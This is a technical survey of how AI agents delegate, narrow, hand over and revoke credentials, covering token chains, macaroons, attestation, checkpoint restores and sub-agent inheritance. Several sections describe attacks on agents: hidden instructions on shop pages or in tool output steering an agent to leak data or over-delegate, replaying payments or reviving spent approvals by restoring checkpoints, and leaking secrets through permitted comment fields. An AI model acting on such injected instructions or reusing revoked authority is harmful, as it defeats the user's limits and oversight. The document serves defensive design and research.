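*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026), an individual's draft standard, recommends a new key pair for every agent session. Tokens would last at most an hour, and preferably 15 minutes. The underlying credentials, such as the login for a user's account, would stay in a vault on a delegation server. The agent would present its token and a signed proof, and the server would make the call and return only the answer. An agent that moved to another runtime would need a new key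 pair and token, but the stored credentials would stay where they were.

A compromised agent still has its token and usually its private key, so Sweeney goes too far in concluding that it has nothing to steal. Someone who copied both could ask the delegation server to act until the token expired or the server cancelled it. But they could not take the stored login itself, which might work for months.

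### Checking the destination

A key identifies whoever holds it, but does not show what software is using it. Sweeney's delegation server must not reject a key merely because it has never seen it before, although it may insist that the user approve the agent or its operator first. An issuer that wants to know more about the cloud server can ask for remote attestation, a signed report from the machine's hardware about the software it has loaded. It would typically work like this:

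1. The issuer sends the cloud server a random number that it has not used before.
2. A protected part of the server's hardware calculates a fingerprint of the loaded software.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprint, the random number and the runtime's new public key. It uses a signing key that the manufacturer has certified.
4. The issuer checks the manufacturer's certificate and the random number, and compares the fingerprint with those of approved runtimes.
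5. If everything matches, the issuer grants a token that works only with the new key.

The random number prevents the server from reusing an old report. The report has to include the public key because a dishonest machine could otherwise forward a report from an honest one and request a token for its own key. The private key should stay inside the protected hardware, or the operator could copy it to an unapproved machine after passing the check.

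A runtime that passes attestation can still run a model that follows a hidden instruction on a shop's page. The model may also run on another company's computers, which the attestation report does not cover. Zhao and Zhao could record which model their software requested from Codex, but had no independent proof of which model answered. Attestation also does not show that the agent's saved state is up to date, because a runtime that loads yesterday's checkpoint has the same software fingerprint as one that loads today's.

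### Handing over the right to buy

Suppose the issuer has approved the cloud server. It now has to issue a token there and cancel the one on the office computer, in either order.

| Moment | Issue first, then cancel | Cancel first, then issue |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handover | Office computer can buy | Office computer can buy |
| Between the two steps | Both can buy | Neither can buy |
| After the handover | Cloud server can buy | Cloud server can buy |
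| If the issuer crashes between the steps | Two holders until the old token expires or someone cancels it | No holder until someone issues a new token |

If the issuer grants the new token first, both machines briefly hold the right, and the company may buy two laptops unless the card company counts purchases against the root grant. If the issuer cancels the old token first, the worst result is usually a delay, although the offer or the day might end before the purchase is made. Cancelling first is therefore safer for a purchase. The order hardly matters for permission to read the shop's catalogue, because two machines reading it do no harm. Zhao and Zhao also stop the source first, and let it resume only after an operator has confirmed that no destination is active.

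Cancelling the old token first works only if the card company learns about the cancellation. Some services check a token's signature and expiry time without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. Suppose the old token expires at 14:15, the issuer cancels it at 14:00 and the cloud server gets a new one at 14:01. Both machines can then make purchases for 14 minutes. The issuer could avoid this by waiting until 14:15 to grant the new token.

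A service that checks every purchase can avoid both gaps. It could store one entry that names the current holder and replace the office computer's key with the cloud server's key in a single database update. Both tokens might exist for a while, but only the one matching the entry would work. Sweeney's delegation server would be a good place for this entry because every request goes through it.

An order already sent causes a further problem, because cancelling the token does not recall it. Suppose the office computer sends its order at 13:59, the connection fails before it receives a reply, and its token is cancelled at 14:00. The cloud server starts up, finds no charge on the card and orders the laptop again. A minute later, the shop processes the first order too.

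Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking first cannot always prevent a duplicate order. Until the original order takes effect, the cloud server has no way to distinguish a slow order from a lost one. If it always replaces a lost order within, say, ten minutes, it will also replace a slow one that has not taken effect by then, and the user will end up with two laptops. Waiting is safe only if the shop guarantees a maximum delay, and Li notes that few services document one.

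The remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the client attaches to a request so that the service carries it out at most once. (It is not a cryptographic key.) Li tested nine models in 25,930 simulated runs with faults such as lost replies and late orders. When the service's records could show whether the request had been carried out, the leading models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, they did so in 56%. Overall, letting agents attach a key to every request that changed something reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. All the remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it when retrying.

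For the handover, the office computer has to pass its idempotency key to the cloud server, or both have to derive it from the user's root grant. Li modelled the test billing service on the payment company Stripe. The service returns the original charge if a client repeats a key with the same details, and rejects the request if the details differ. So if the cloud server found a different laptop for $1,390 and used the original key, it would get an error instead of buying a second laptop.

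A single runtime has a similar problem with ordering, because it must both act and record that it has acted. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built 96 test workflows with payments, messages and other outside actions, and made each one fail between the two steps. When the agent acted first, 90 of the 96 recoveries went wrong, typically by repeating the action. When it recorded first, 93 went wrong, typically by skipping an action that had never happened. Changing the order therefore does not solve the problem. The figures do not measure how often it occurs in practice, because the researchers caused every failure at the worst moment.

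### When a valid credential changes its meaning

Even when a handover leaves exactly one holder, that holder can receive the wrong authority. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one approved summary to Alice. The written policy records the summary and recipient correctly, but the system that issues the credential turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service finds the credential genuine, so it would also deliver a message to Bob.

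The laptop's receipt is open to the same error. The office computer's mail service might accept a token restricted to the accounts department, while the cloud server's service understands only "may send mail". Zhou and Zhang state the condition that a translation has to meet:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

- P is the policy that the user approved.
- M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that put the policy into practice.
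- E(M(P)) is the set of effects that those controls allow.
- α describes each effect in the terms used by the policy, for example by identifying an email address as the accounts department.
- ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits.

The new controls must allow only effects that the approved policy allows. The cloud server fails this condition because its controls allow mail to a stranger and the policy does not. To meet the condition, either the mail service or a component that handles the request earlier must check the recipient. The condition does not require the new controls to allow everything the policy allows, so a cloud server that could not send mail at all would satisfy it, even though the accounts department would never receive the receipt.

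Limits on totals need more care, because one charge of $1,420 is within the policy but two are not. For such policies, Zhou and Zhang apply the condition to whole histories of actions. During a handover, that history has to include both machines' actions. If each machine checks only its own purchases, both can satisfy the condition and the company can still end up with two laptops.

A program can check the condition automatically only if the policy and the tool descriptions are in a language simple enough for the program to reach a definite answer, the descriptions cover every possible effect, and the agent cannot bypass the controls. The descriptions may be wrong in a new runtime. For example, its mail tool may have the same name as the old one but also send a copy of every message to an archive company.

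Words can also change meaning when a grant moves to another runtime. "Today" may end several hours later on a server in another time zone, and "accounts" may refer to a different address in the new machine's contact list. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 such expressions in the saved state and execution records of the agents they tested. The most common was "now", with 222 uses, followed by "current state" and "this environment". In one demonstration, a user had authorised a forwarding rule for a test mailbox. After the agent went back to an earlier point in its work, the mail service had a different mailbox selected and applied the rule to real mail. Wu and colleagues recommend replacing such expressions with exact values. For the laptop, the user's grant should therefore contain a full email address and an expiry time with a time zone.

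### Restoring and copying an agent's past

Many agent systems save checkpoints so that an agent can return to an earlier point after an error. Restoring a checkpoint loads its saved state into a runtime, while forking starts an additional copy of the agent from it. Neither operation changes anything at the card company. An agent restored to a point before a purchase may still have the payment token but no record of having used it.

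*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two attacks based on this. In one, called Action Replay, an agent does something irreversible, returns to an earlier checkpoint and does it again. This can happen by accident, but an outsider whose service the agent uses may also be able to trigger it by causing a crash. Banks often detect repeated payments by their reference numbers. A conventional program would usually resend the same number, but a language model writes the request afresh and may generate a new one, so the bank treats it as a new payment.

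In Authority Resurrection, restoring an agent from an old checkpoint brings back a single-use approval that the agent has already used, because the checkpoint still contains it. A dishonest employee could then direct the restored agent to use the approval for something else. A service that checks only the signature will accept the approval again, but one that keeps its own list of used approvals will refuse it.

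Zheng and colleagues tested both attacks using the agent software Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, with simulated outside services. All 10 restores led to a duplicate payment, while none of the 10 runs without a restore did. Both attempts to reuse an approval succeeded against a service that checked only the signature, and none succeeded against one that kept a list of used approvals. The tests were few and used only one model, and the researchers placed the checkpoints just before the irreversible action. The result for approvals depends less on the sample, because a signature stays the same however many times it is used.

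They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of repeated or leftover tool effects in all of them. None guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. The survey is weaker evidence about restoring, because some of the reports concern tools that ran twice for other reasons. But one report from outside the 12 closely matches Authority Resurrection. In HashiCorp Vault, a system for storing secrets, a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a snapshot of the database.

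Wu and colleagues later examined five systems in 1,735 test runs. Only 40 runs (2.3%) left an outside effect that the restored agent no longer had a record of. The researchers attribute the low figure to their test tasks, few of which changed anything outside the agent's environment. A more complete checkpoint does not remove the problem. One of the systems, E2B, saves the files and memory of an agent's environment, and its restored agents had no missing or inconsistent internal state, but some still relied on outdated information about the outside world.

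Zheng and colleagues propose a defence, ACRFence, that would sit between the agent and its tools and record every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the record. If the request meant the same as a recorded one, ACRFence would return the earlier answer without repeating the action. If it differed in substance, ACRFence would block it until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. ACRFence would also warn the agent when it was about to reuse a spent credential.

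The researchers tested the attacks but had not yet implemented the defence. They accept that the second model could misjudge a request or that an attacker could fool it. The warning also seems too weak, since an agent can ignore it. A list of used approvals kept by the service does not have this weakness.

There is still little research on restoring agents to an earlier state. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to do this. Later studies of remedies take different approaches from ACRFence. In a large experiment, Li's idempotency keys reduced duplicates when messages were lost or delayed, but the experiment did not test restores. The keys would help after a restore only if the agent reused its original key. Agents in the ACRFence experiment invented new reference numbers instead of reusing the originals, so the runtime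 should supply the key and keep it outside the checkpoint.

In August 2026, Zheng and a largely different group published *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026), which presents a checker that decides whether a restore is safe before it happens. The paper uses an example close to the one here. A school approves the purchase of one laptop, and the agent authorises payment to one supplier. The agent then returns to a checkpoint from before the approval to look at another supplier.

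The runtime keeps a record, which the agent cannot edit, that links the old and new approval requests to the same action. The restored agent therefore reuses the existing approval and cannot obtain a second one. The checker finds every way the task could still finish within the school's rules, discards any that could leave a required result impossible to complete, and rejects the restore if none remain. Paying the second supplier would break the rules, so the runtime does not allow it.

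The group proved the core of the method correct in the proof-checking language Lean. The method passed its 19 dedicated tests, and checking an accepted restore took at most 53 milliseconds. These results do not show how well the checker would work with a live agent and a real card company. The method also requires every tool call to pass through the trusted runtime, and someone has to register the possible steps of the task. Registering them may be difficult if the agent discovers new shops as it goes, although the design allows verified additions.

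*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a simpler rule for forks. When its runtime creates a copy from a checkpoint, it checks the original agent's current rights and removes any that have expired, have been revoked or allow only a limited number of uses. A forked shopping assistant could still read the catalogue but would have no right to charge the card. The rule works only if the copy has no other way to pay. A snapshot like E2B's, which includes memory and can start several environments, would also copy a payment token and any private key in that memory, so the card company could not tell the copies apart.

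## Inheritance of authority by sub-agents

Starting a new agent can duplicate authority by accident, just as restoring or copying one can. When the assistant starts a sub-agent to compare prices, the sub-agent may be able to charge the company card although nobody decided that it should. A sub-agent can "inherit" its parent's authority in two ways. Under automatic inheritance, the sub-agent can do whatever its parent can, because the two share a login session, a user account or stored credentials. Under endowment, the parent chooses what authority to give the sub-agent when starting it.

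### What sub-agents get automatically

Operating systems mostly pass authority on automatically. On Unix, a new program normally runs under the same user account as the program that started it. It also usually receives a copy of that program's environment variables, named settings in which developers often store tokens. If one of them contains the assistant's payment token, a sub-agent started as a new program gets the token too. A sub-agent that shares the assistant's browser session is logged in to the same shops, with the same card saved.

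Agent products differ in what they pass to another agent by default. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, a sub-agent had a separate conversation but received all the main agent's tools unless its definition listed particular ones. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, developers that year gave each agent its own tools, but an agent that took over a task could by default read the whole conversation so far, including any approval code in it.

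Removing a tool from a sub-agent's list does not remove the sub-agent's access to the credentials that tool uses. A sub-agent without the payment tool may still be able to run shell commands under the user's account and find the payment token in a file. It is safer to start a sub-agent under its own account, with no stored credentials, and then add what it needs.

### Choosing what a sub-agent starts with

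The object-capability model, which goes back to a 1966 proposal by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, makes endowment the rule. Everything in the model is an object, and an object can act on another only by sending it a message, which requires a reference to the recipient. An object cannot forge a reference, but it can obtain one in four ways.

| Way | Rule | In the laptop purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Initial conditions | An object has the reference when the system starts | The operator starts the assistant with references to the catalogue, the card and the mail tool |
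| Parenthood | An object that creates another gets the only reference to it | The assistant starts the sub-agent, and at first nobody else can send it messages |
| Endowment | The creator gives the new object some of its own references | The assistant gives the sub-agent the catalogue and nothing else |
| Introduction | An object with references to two others sends one of them a reference to the other | The assistant later sends the sub-agent a reference to a second shop's catalogue |

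The sub-agent can't get the card from the catalogue service, because that service has no reference to the card. Only the assistant could give the sub-agent one. So an auditor can trace these connections to work out who might ever hold the card, without predicting what any model will do. The sub-agent can still ask the assistant to buy something.

This reasoning fails if there is another route to the card. A sub-agent that can search the user's files doesn't need an introduction.

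### Attenuation as an order on grants

A parent that endows its sub-agent should be able to give it less than it has itself, but never more. To enforce this, a system needs an exact way to compare two grants. Each one can be written as g = (P, b, t, d):

- P is the set of permitted pairs of an operation and a resource, such as charging the company card.
- b is the budget, the most the holder may spend.
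- t is the time at which the grant expires.
- d is the number of further handovers allowed.

One grant is no broader than another if none of its parts is larger:

g′ ≤ g if and only if P′ ⊆ P, b′ ≤ b, t′ ≤ t and d′ ≤ d

Each handover also uses up one level of depth, so a holder of g can pass on g′ only if d is at least 1 and g′ ≤ (P, b, t, d − 1).

A grant has to list operations and resources as pairs, such as "read catalogue" and "charge card". If it listed the operations separately from the resources, the holder could combine them freely and read the card's statements, which nobody intended. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, likewise compares sets of pairs, each consisting of a tool and the values that an agent may send to it.

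If every grant in a chain is no broader than the one before it, the last is no broader than the first, so a service can check the chain by comparing neighbouring grants. Some grants cannot be ranked, such as $1,000 until tomorrow and $1,500 until tonight, because each is broader in one respect. Neither could be the parent of the other. A missing limit counts as no limit, so *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) rejects a child grant that leaves out a restriction its parent had.

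Niyikiza and Asor allow a child grant to match its parent grant in everything except depth. Sweeney requires a strict subset, so the child grant must carry less authority. This adds little protection, because Sweeney's grants include an expiry time and a parent could comply by making the child grant expire one second earlier than its own.

### A chain of three grants

The earlier advice was to forbid the assistant from passing on the right to charge the card. Suppose the user allows it this time, and the assistant divides the work between a buying sub-agent that picks the offer and a checkout sub-agent that places the order.

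| | Assistant | Buying sub-agent | Checkout sub-agent | Rejected grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given by | user | assistant | buying sub-agent | buying sub-agent |
| May do | read catalogue, charge card, send receipt to accounts | read catalogue, charge card at one shop | charge card at that shop | charge card at that shop |
| Budget | $1,500 | $1,450 | $1,420 | $1,480 |
| Expires | 18:00 | 15:00 | 14:30 | 14:30 |
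| Further handovers | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The buying sub-agent tries to make the rejected grant when the shop offers express delivery for another $60. The total of $1,480 is within the user's limit, but the buying sub-agent has only $1,450 and cannot grant more than that. It would have to ask the assistant, which could issue a new grant for $1,480. A check against the user's grant alone would have missed the violation, and the assistant's lower limit would have had no effect.

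The order compares each child with its parent but not with its siblings. If the assistant gave two sub-agents $1,450 each, both grants would pass this comparison, so something still has to count purchases against the root grant.

### Macaroons

A system could enforce this order by asking the issuer for a new token at every handover, as in token exchange. The issuer would have to be reachable whenever an agent started another, which may be many times a minute. Macaroons, introduced in 2014 by researchers mainly at Google, let the holder of a token narrow it without contacting the issuer. They use a keyed hash called HMAC, which turns a secret key and a text into a short signature. Someone who sees the signature cannot work out the key or compute the signature for a different text.

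For the laptop, a macaroon would work as follows:

1. The card company has a secret key K. It writes an identifier for the purchase and computes s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier).
2. It adds the restriction "at most $1,500" and computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "at most $1,500"). It gives the assistant the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but not s₀.
3. The assistant adds "only at this shop" and computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "only at this shop"). It gives the sub-agent the identifier, both restrictions and s₂, but not s₁.
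4. The sub-agent sends all of this to the card company with its order.
5. The card company starts from K, repeats the calculation and compares the result with s₂. It then checks that the order meets both restrictions.

Each signature is the key for the next. To remove the shop restriction, the sub-agent would need s₁, which it cannot recover from s₂. It can add a restriction of "at most $2,000", but this has no effect because the card company requires every restriction to hold. The assistant still has s₁ and can use the broader macaroon itself, so this delegation is a form of sharing.

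Asor objects to macaroons because checking one requires the secret key, and anyone with that key can also make new macaroons. This does not matter if the card company does all the checking, but if the company's own reference monitor or several shops also need to check, each of them could authorise purchases. Niyikiza adds that macaroons do not require the presenter to prove possession of a key, so a thief can use a copied macaroon. Their restrictions are also free-form text that perhaps only the target service can interpret, so it is hard for anyone else to tell whether one token is narrower than another.

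### Signed delegation chains

Public-key signatures avoid the shared secret, because the key that checks a signature cannot make one. Niyikiza's tokens would work like this:

1. The issuer signs a root token with the user's limits and the assistant's public key.
2. The assistant writes a child token with narrower limits, the sub-agent's public key and a hash of the root token. It signs the child with its own private key.
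3. The sub-agent sends both tokens with its order. It also signs a short statement of which tool it is calling and with what values.
4. The card company checks the root token with the issuer's public key. It checks the child token with the assistant's public key, which it finds in the root token.
5. It recomputes the hash, confirms that the child's limits are no broader than the root's, and checks the order against the child's limits.
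6. It checks the sub-agent's statement with the public key in the child token.

The card company needs only the issuer's public key, so neither it nor the agents have to contact the issuer during the purchase. The sub-agent receives a copy of the assistant's token as part of the chain but can't use it, because it lacks the assistant's private key. In an example from an earlier version of Niyikiza's design, a root token lasts an hour and lets an agent delegate the rights to read any file in a folder and to search an index, but not use those rights itself. The child token lets another agent read one report for half an hour.

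The hash ties a child token to one parent. Suppose the assistant has separate tokens for buying a laptop and a monitor, each with a $1,500 limit, and makes a child of the laptop token. Without the hash, a sub-agent could present that child with the monitor token. The signature and limit checks would pass, and the records would attribute the laptop to the monitor purchase. Sweeney describes a similar weakness in token exchange, disclosed on the OAuth working group's mailing list in February 2026. A compromised program can submit a subject token from one delegation and an actor token from another, and receive a properly signed token for a delegation that never took place.

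An agent can still write a child token that is too broad. The buying sub-agent can sign the $1,480 grant, and no one finds the mistake until the card company refuses the order. A server in the middle would have refused to issue the token.

The checker does not need the issuer, but for payments Niyikiza requires it to remember which statements it has accepted. Otherwise, someone who intercepted the sub-agent's signed statement could repeat it for about a minute, because Niyikiza allows clocks to differ by 30 seconds in either direction. If the card company runs several servers, they must share this record. The sub-agent could still sign a second statement for a second laptop, since Niyikiza's tokens do not limit how often an agent uses them.

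### Three drafts for agent tokens

Niyikiza's and Asor's designs are Internet-Drafts, proposals that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth and other internet standards. A draft lapses after six months unless someone replaces it. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes keeping the issuer involved.

| | Niyikiza | Liu and colleagues | Asor |
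|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | tools, limits on the values sent to them, holder's key, hash of the parent token | user, current agent, and a signed record of each handover | named operations with limits, fingerprint of the holder's key, hash of the parent token |
| Check at the handover | none needed | authorisation server | none needed |
| Check at use | whoever protects the tool, using the issuer's public key | the service that receives the token | whoever protects the tool, using the root's public key and a stored list of revoked tokens |
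| Standing on 5 December 2026 | individual draft, expires 17 December | individual draft, expires 8 December | individual draft, expires 7 March 2027 |

In Liu and colleagues' extension of token exchange, the assistant asks the authorisation server for a token for the sub-agent. The server checks that the assistant's own token is valid and permits delegation, that the sub-agent is genuine, and that the new rights are no broader than the assistant's. It then adds a signed record of who delegated to whom and when. Liu and colleagues recommend, but do not require, that the assistant sign the record too, so that a compromised server cannot invent a delegation and the assistant cannot later deny having made one. The field for the limits applied at each handover is also optional, so a chain with only the required fields would show that the assistant had delegated to the sub-agent but not what limits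 it set.

The server can also ask the user for approval. It sends the assistant a link, the user sees which agent would receive which rights, and the assistant repeats its request after the user approves. Liu and colleagues recommend this step for financial transactions and for any agent the user has not authorised before. If every sub-agent is new, the user could get a request each time one starts, but Liu and colleagues allow the server to skip the question when the user has given a standing authorisation, for example for any agent from a particular company. Neither offline design includes this step, although Niyikiza leaves room for an extension that requires signed approvals.

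A system built for either Niyikiza's or Asor's design could misread the other, though the two look very similar. Both use a field called "del_max_depth", but Niyikiza counts handovers after the root token and Asor counts all the tokens in the chain, so the laptop chain needs a value of 2 under Niyikiza's design and 3 under Asor's. They also differ on new restrictions. Asor's rules let a child token restrict something that its parent left open. Under Niyikiza's, a parent that restricts any argument sent to a tool must list every argument an agent may send. If the user's token limited only the amount of a charge, the assistant could not restrict the shop later, and the payment tool would refuse any order that named one. The user's token would have to list the shop as well and allow any value for it.

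Asor's checking procedure also has two gaps as written. First, it requires a valid signature on every token but specifies the signer only for the root. Niyikiza requires the holder of each parent token to sign the child. Without that rule, someone who had only seen the assistant's token might create a child token for their own key. Second, Asor's depth check compares the chain's length only with the root's limit, so a lower limit set by an agent in the middle has no effect. Niyikiza checks the limit in every token. Both gaps look easy to close, but they show that working out the idea of attenuation does not by itself produce a safe standard. Niyikiza calls the rules for comparing limits novel and had not finished formally verifying them as of June.

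Niyikiza's and Asor's designs gain speed and independence from the issuer, but an issuer that never receives the child tokens cannot easily cancel one. Asor describes the offline design and Sweeney's delegation server as two halves of one design, which differ in whether a server is in the path. Sweeney's server can also enforce a maximum number of calls, since every call passes through it. A server seems the better choice for a single purchase on a company card, where a few seconds' delay hardly matters. Offline chains make more sense for hundreds of sub-agents that only read catalogues.

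No working group has adopted any of the three drafts, and none has become a standard. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher told the OAuth group on 1 June that it had received 32 drafts related to agents in six months, seven of them on the mechanics of delegation. Fletcher asked whether it was too early to try to combine those seven. The group had no agreed way to choose, and its chair first wanted to see discussion and people willing to deploy a proposal. Sweeney reports that the group received a new charter that month, which explicitly covers agents acting for users, and a draft IETF charter lists "Complex Delegation" among its topics.

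Two later proposals, *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026), also describe chains in which each link narrows the authority granted by the previous one. Asor hopes to converge with Niyikiza. By September, a neighbouring IETF group had adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), but Sweeney notes that it leaves the mechanics of delegation to OAuth.

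### Keeping the grant in a policy engine

A sub-agent does not need a token that describes its authority if a trusted component keeps the description. Windley (2026), in *Delegation as Data*, demonstrates this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and Cedar, a language for access policies. A policy engine reads the policies and decides whether to allow each request. For the laptop, the process would be as follows:

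1. Before starting the sub-agent, the assistant creates a delegation record, which might allow it to read the catalogue until 15:00. The system ties the record to the sub-agent's session.
2. The sub-agent tries to do something, and an enforcement component outside the model intercepts the request.
3. The component finds the record for that session and checks that it has not expired. Cedar does not consult a clock, so the component has to do this.
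4. It checks that the record includes the requested action and adds the record's limits to the request.
5. It sends the request to the policy engine, identifying the requester as a sub-agent and not as a full agent.
6. The engine applies the same fixed policies as always and allows or refuses the request.

A new delegation changes the data the policies use but not the policies. Administrators can therefore review the policies once, and agents never write them. Treating sub-agents as a separate type of principal also reduces the chance that a rule meant for the assistant will apply to a sub-agent by mistake.

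The sub-agent has no delegation token to copy, and the operator can end its authority by deleting a record. But all its actions must go through the enforcement component, which raises the problem of credentials within reach again. Windley also stresses that the design works only inside one organisation. The card company cannot see the record, so it has to trust that the runtime checked it. With a signed chain, the card company could check the limits itself. A company could use both, with records for its own tools and a signed token for the card.

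Windley's assistant decides how much of its authority to delegate, guided by its prompts. It cannot delegate more than it has, but nothing else restricts its choice. An assistant that has followed a hidden instruction on a shop's page could therefore give a sub-agent all its authority. Windley calls this a deliberate simplification and suggests that stricter systems could require human approval or limit which rights an agent can delegate. The demonstration shows how such a system would work but does not measure how well it resists attacks.

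### When an agent's successor takes over

So far the parent has kept running while its sub-agents worked. Now suppose the operator replaces the assistant's model after it has chosen the laptop but before it has paid, or the assistant crashes and the operator starts another agent to finish the job. Should the user's grant pass to the successor?

In practice, the answer often depends on where the private key is. A key-bound token identifies a key, not a model, so if the runtime keeps the key and only the model changes, the card company accepts the next order without noticing. Sweeney, however, wants the delegation server to cancel an agent's tokens when the agent terminates, so a new agent would have to request new ones. Neither outcome requires anyone to consider whether the successor is fit for the job. Sweeney lets an agent state which model it uses when it logs in, but this is optional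 and the server has no other evidence that the statement is true.

The argument for continuity is that the user authorised a purchase and probably didn't care which model made it. When a company appoints a new treasurer, that person can sign cheques because the authority belongs to the office. Zhao and Zhao similarly treat an agent as something that keeps its identity and pending tasks when its model changes. Suppliers also update models often, and a user who had to approve every update would soon approve them without reading. A laptop offer might also expire while the request waited.

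The argument for a fresh grant is that the user may have relied on how the old model behaved, and a new model might take risks that the old one would have avoided. A successor may also lack information its predecessor had. If the user had mentioned in conversation that the laptop must not be refurbished, a new agent that received only the token would have the price limit but not that condition. The law in common-law countries treats an agent's appointment as personal, which is why it limits onward delegation and why an agent's authority ends at death instead of passing to the agent's heirs.

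An outgoing agent can pass its authority to a successor through a signed chain. It signs a child token with the same limits for the successor's key, and Niyikiza advises issuers to allow enough depth in the chain for this. The successor cannot expand that authority or extend the deadline. But the outgoing agent must still be running to sign the token, so this doesn't help after a crash. As Asor points out, the parent token also stays valid, so both agents could buy a laptop. An assistant compromised by prompt injection could also choose an attacker's agent as its successor.

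Ideally, the user or the company would settle this in the root grant. They could name acceptable successors, such as any model the company has approved, much as Liu and colleagues allow standing authorisations for delegates. Without such a clause, a successor could reasonably keep reading the catalogue but should ask again before using the card. Either way, it should receive only what is left of the grant. If the old assistant has already ordered the laptop, the new one may send the receipt to accounts but may not spend any more.

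## What narrowing authority at each handover does and does not guarantee

If every delegate receives a subset of its giver's authority, each action stays within the user's grant, because the last grant in a chain is no broader than the first. This guarantee does not extend to the whole workflow, which consists of many actions by several agents. A workflow can still go wrong when a permitted message contains a secret, when agents share a limit or combine their permissions, or when the user's grant was too broad from the start.

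### What DelegateGuard checks

In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) built a reference monitor around narrowing and then looked for attacks it could not stop. Each grant in their system has seven parts, and one for the laptop's receipt might look like this:

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | the agent that may use the grant | receipt sub-agent |
| Purpose | the task it serves | laptop purchase/receipt |
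| Labels | the kinds of data the holder may move | receipt |
| Operations | what the holder may do | send |
| Destinations | where the data may go | accounts inbox |
| Depth | how many further handovers are possible | 0 |
| Revocation bit | whether someone has withdrawn the grant | not withdrawn |

A trusted component outside the model, called the adapter, creates the root grant from the user's request. An agent can then give another agent a grant that is no broader than its own and has a lower depth. Before any action that moves data, the monitor checks that:

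- the agent is the holder of the grant
- the action's purpose is the grant's purpose or part of it
- the grant includes the operation and the destination
- the grant includes every label on the data
- nobody has revoked this grant or any grant above it in the chain

The monitor refuses the action if any condition fails. As long as every action passes through the monitor, each transmission therefore has an unbroken chain of active grants back to the user, regardless of the model's input or the action it selects. But the grant has no field for an amount or a number of uses, so it cannot set a limit such as "one laptop" or "$1,500 at most".

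### The attacks that it stops

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the monitor on five office workflows: sorting email, scheduling meetings, summarising a contract, reviewing code and updating customer records. They hid an instruction in a tool's output, shared memory or a message from another agent. The instruction was for the agent to send data to an outsider, create a delegate with broader authority, or continue after the user had cancelled the task. This gave 45 attacked workflows, each paired with a harmless version to detect a monitor that blocked everything.

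In scripted runs, the monitor stopped all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 harmless tasks. Tran-Truong and colleagues acknowledge that this mainly confirms that the program follows its own rules, because the attacks openly broke them. They also gave the attacked workflows to two language models. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and the monitor blocked all of these actions. Both are small open models from 2024, so these rates are poor evidence of how often a current agent would obey a hidden instruction.

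A longer test with Qwen2.5-7B let agents exchange messages and retry after a refusal. Without the DelegateGuard monitor, 38 of 45 attacked runs leaked data. With it, 9 did, and all 45 harmless runs finished. All nine leaks came from code review. Each workflow had nine attacked runs, so every attacked code review run leaked data despite the monitor, and no attacked run in the other workflows did.

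The researchers then compared it with simpler defences in scripted runs of complete workflows. An allowlist is a fixed list of permitted destinations. Label tracking checks which kinds of data may go where, but not who holds the authority to send them. An output monitor scans outgoing messages for the secret itself.

| Defence | Attacked runs that leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
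| None | 73% | 100% |
| Allowlist | 20% | 100% |
| Label tracking | 20% | 100% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |
| Output monitor | 0% | 20% |

A plain allowlist thus leaked no more often than DelegateGuard. DelegateGuard did better in ten other cases, which it refused and the allowlist permitted. In five, a worker tried to finish its job after the user had cancelled the task. In the other five, a worker tried to send the wrong data through a permitted tool, as the receipt sub-agent would if it mailed a customer list to accounts.

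The wrong-data result depends on agents declaring their labels honestly. In the design, the software that fetches data attaches the labels, but the check relied on whatever labels the acting agent declared. An agent that declared none would pass, because the empty set is a subset of every set. A real system would need a trusted component to track the labels as agents copy and rewrite the data.

### Secrets that leave through a permitted destination

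The code-review workflow failed even though the agent, purpose, operation and destination were all correct, because the worker had to post its review in a comment that outsiders could read. An attacker could get the worker to include details of an unpublished vulnerability in that review.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that no check of this kind, nor any other that ignores the content and amount of data, can prevent such a leak. If the check allows an agent to post a harmless comment, it must also allow an otherwise identical comment that contains a secret, because it has no information that distinguishes the two. Anyone who can read the destination can then read the secret. Allowlists and simple label tracking have the same limitation.

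The proof assumes that both comments have the same labels. Finer labels could separate an approved finding from an embargoed detail, but someone would have to apply them correctly to text that a model had just rewritten.

The laptop purchase has a destination like this too, because the shop's order form may have a box for delivery notes, and the shop can read whatever the assistant types there. A hidden instruction could make the assistant enter the company's confidential budget there while ordering a permitted laptop at a permitted price. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) likewise found that systems with a coordinating agent remained exposed to prompt injection even when their database had access controls.

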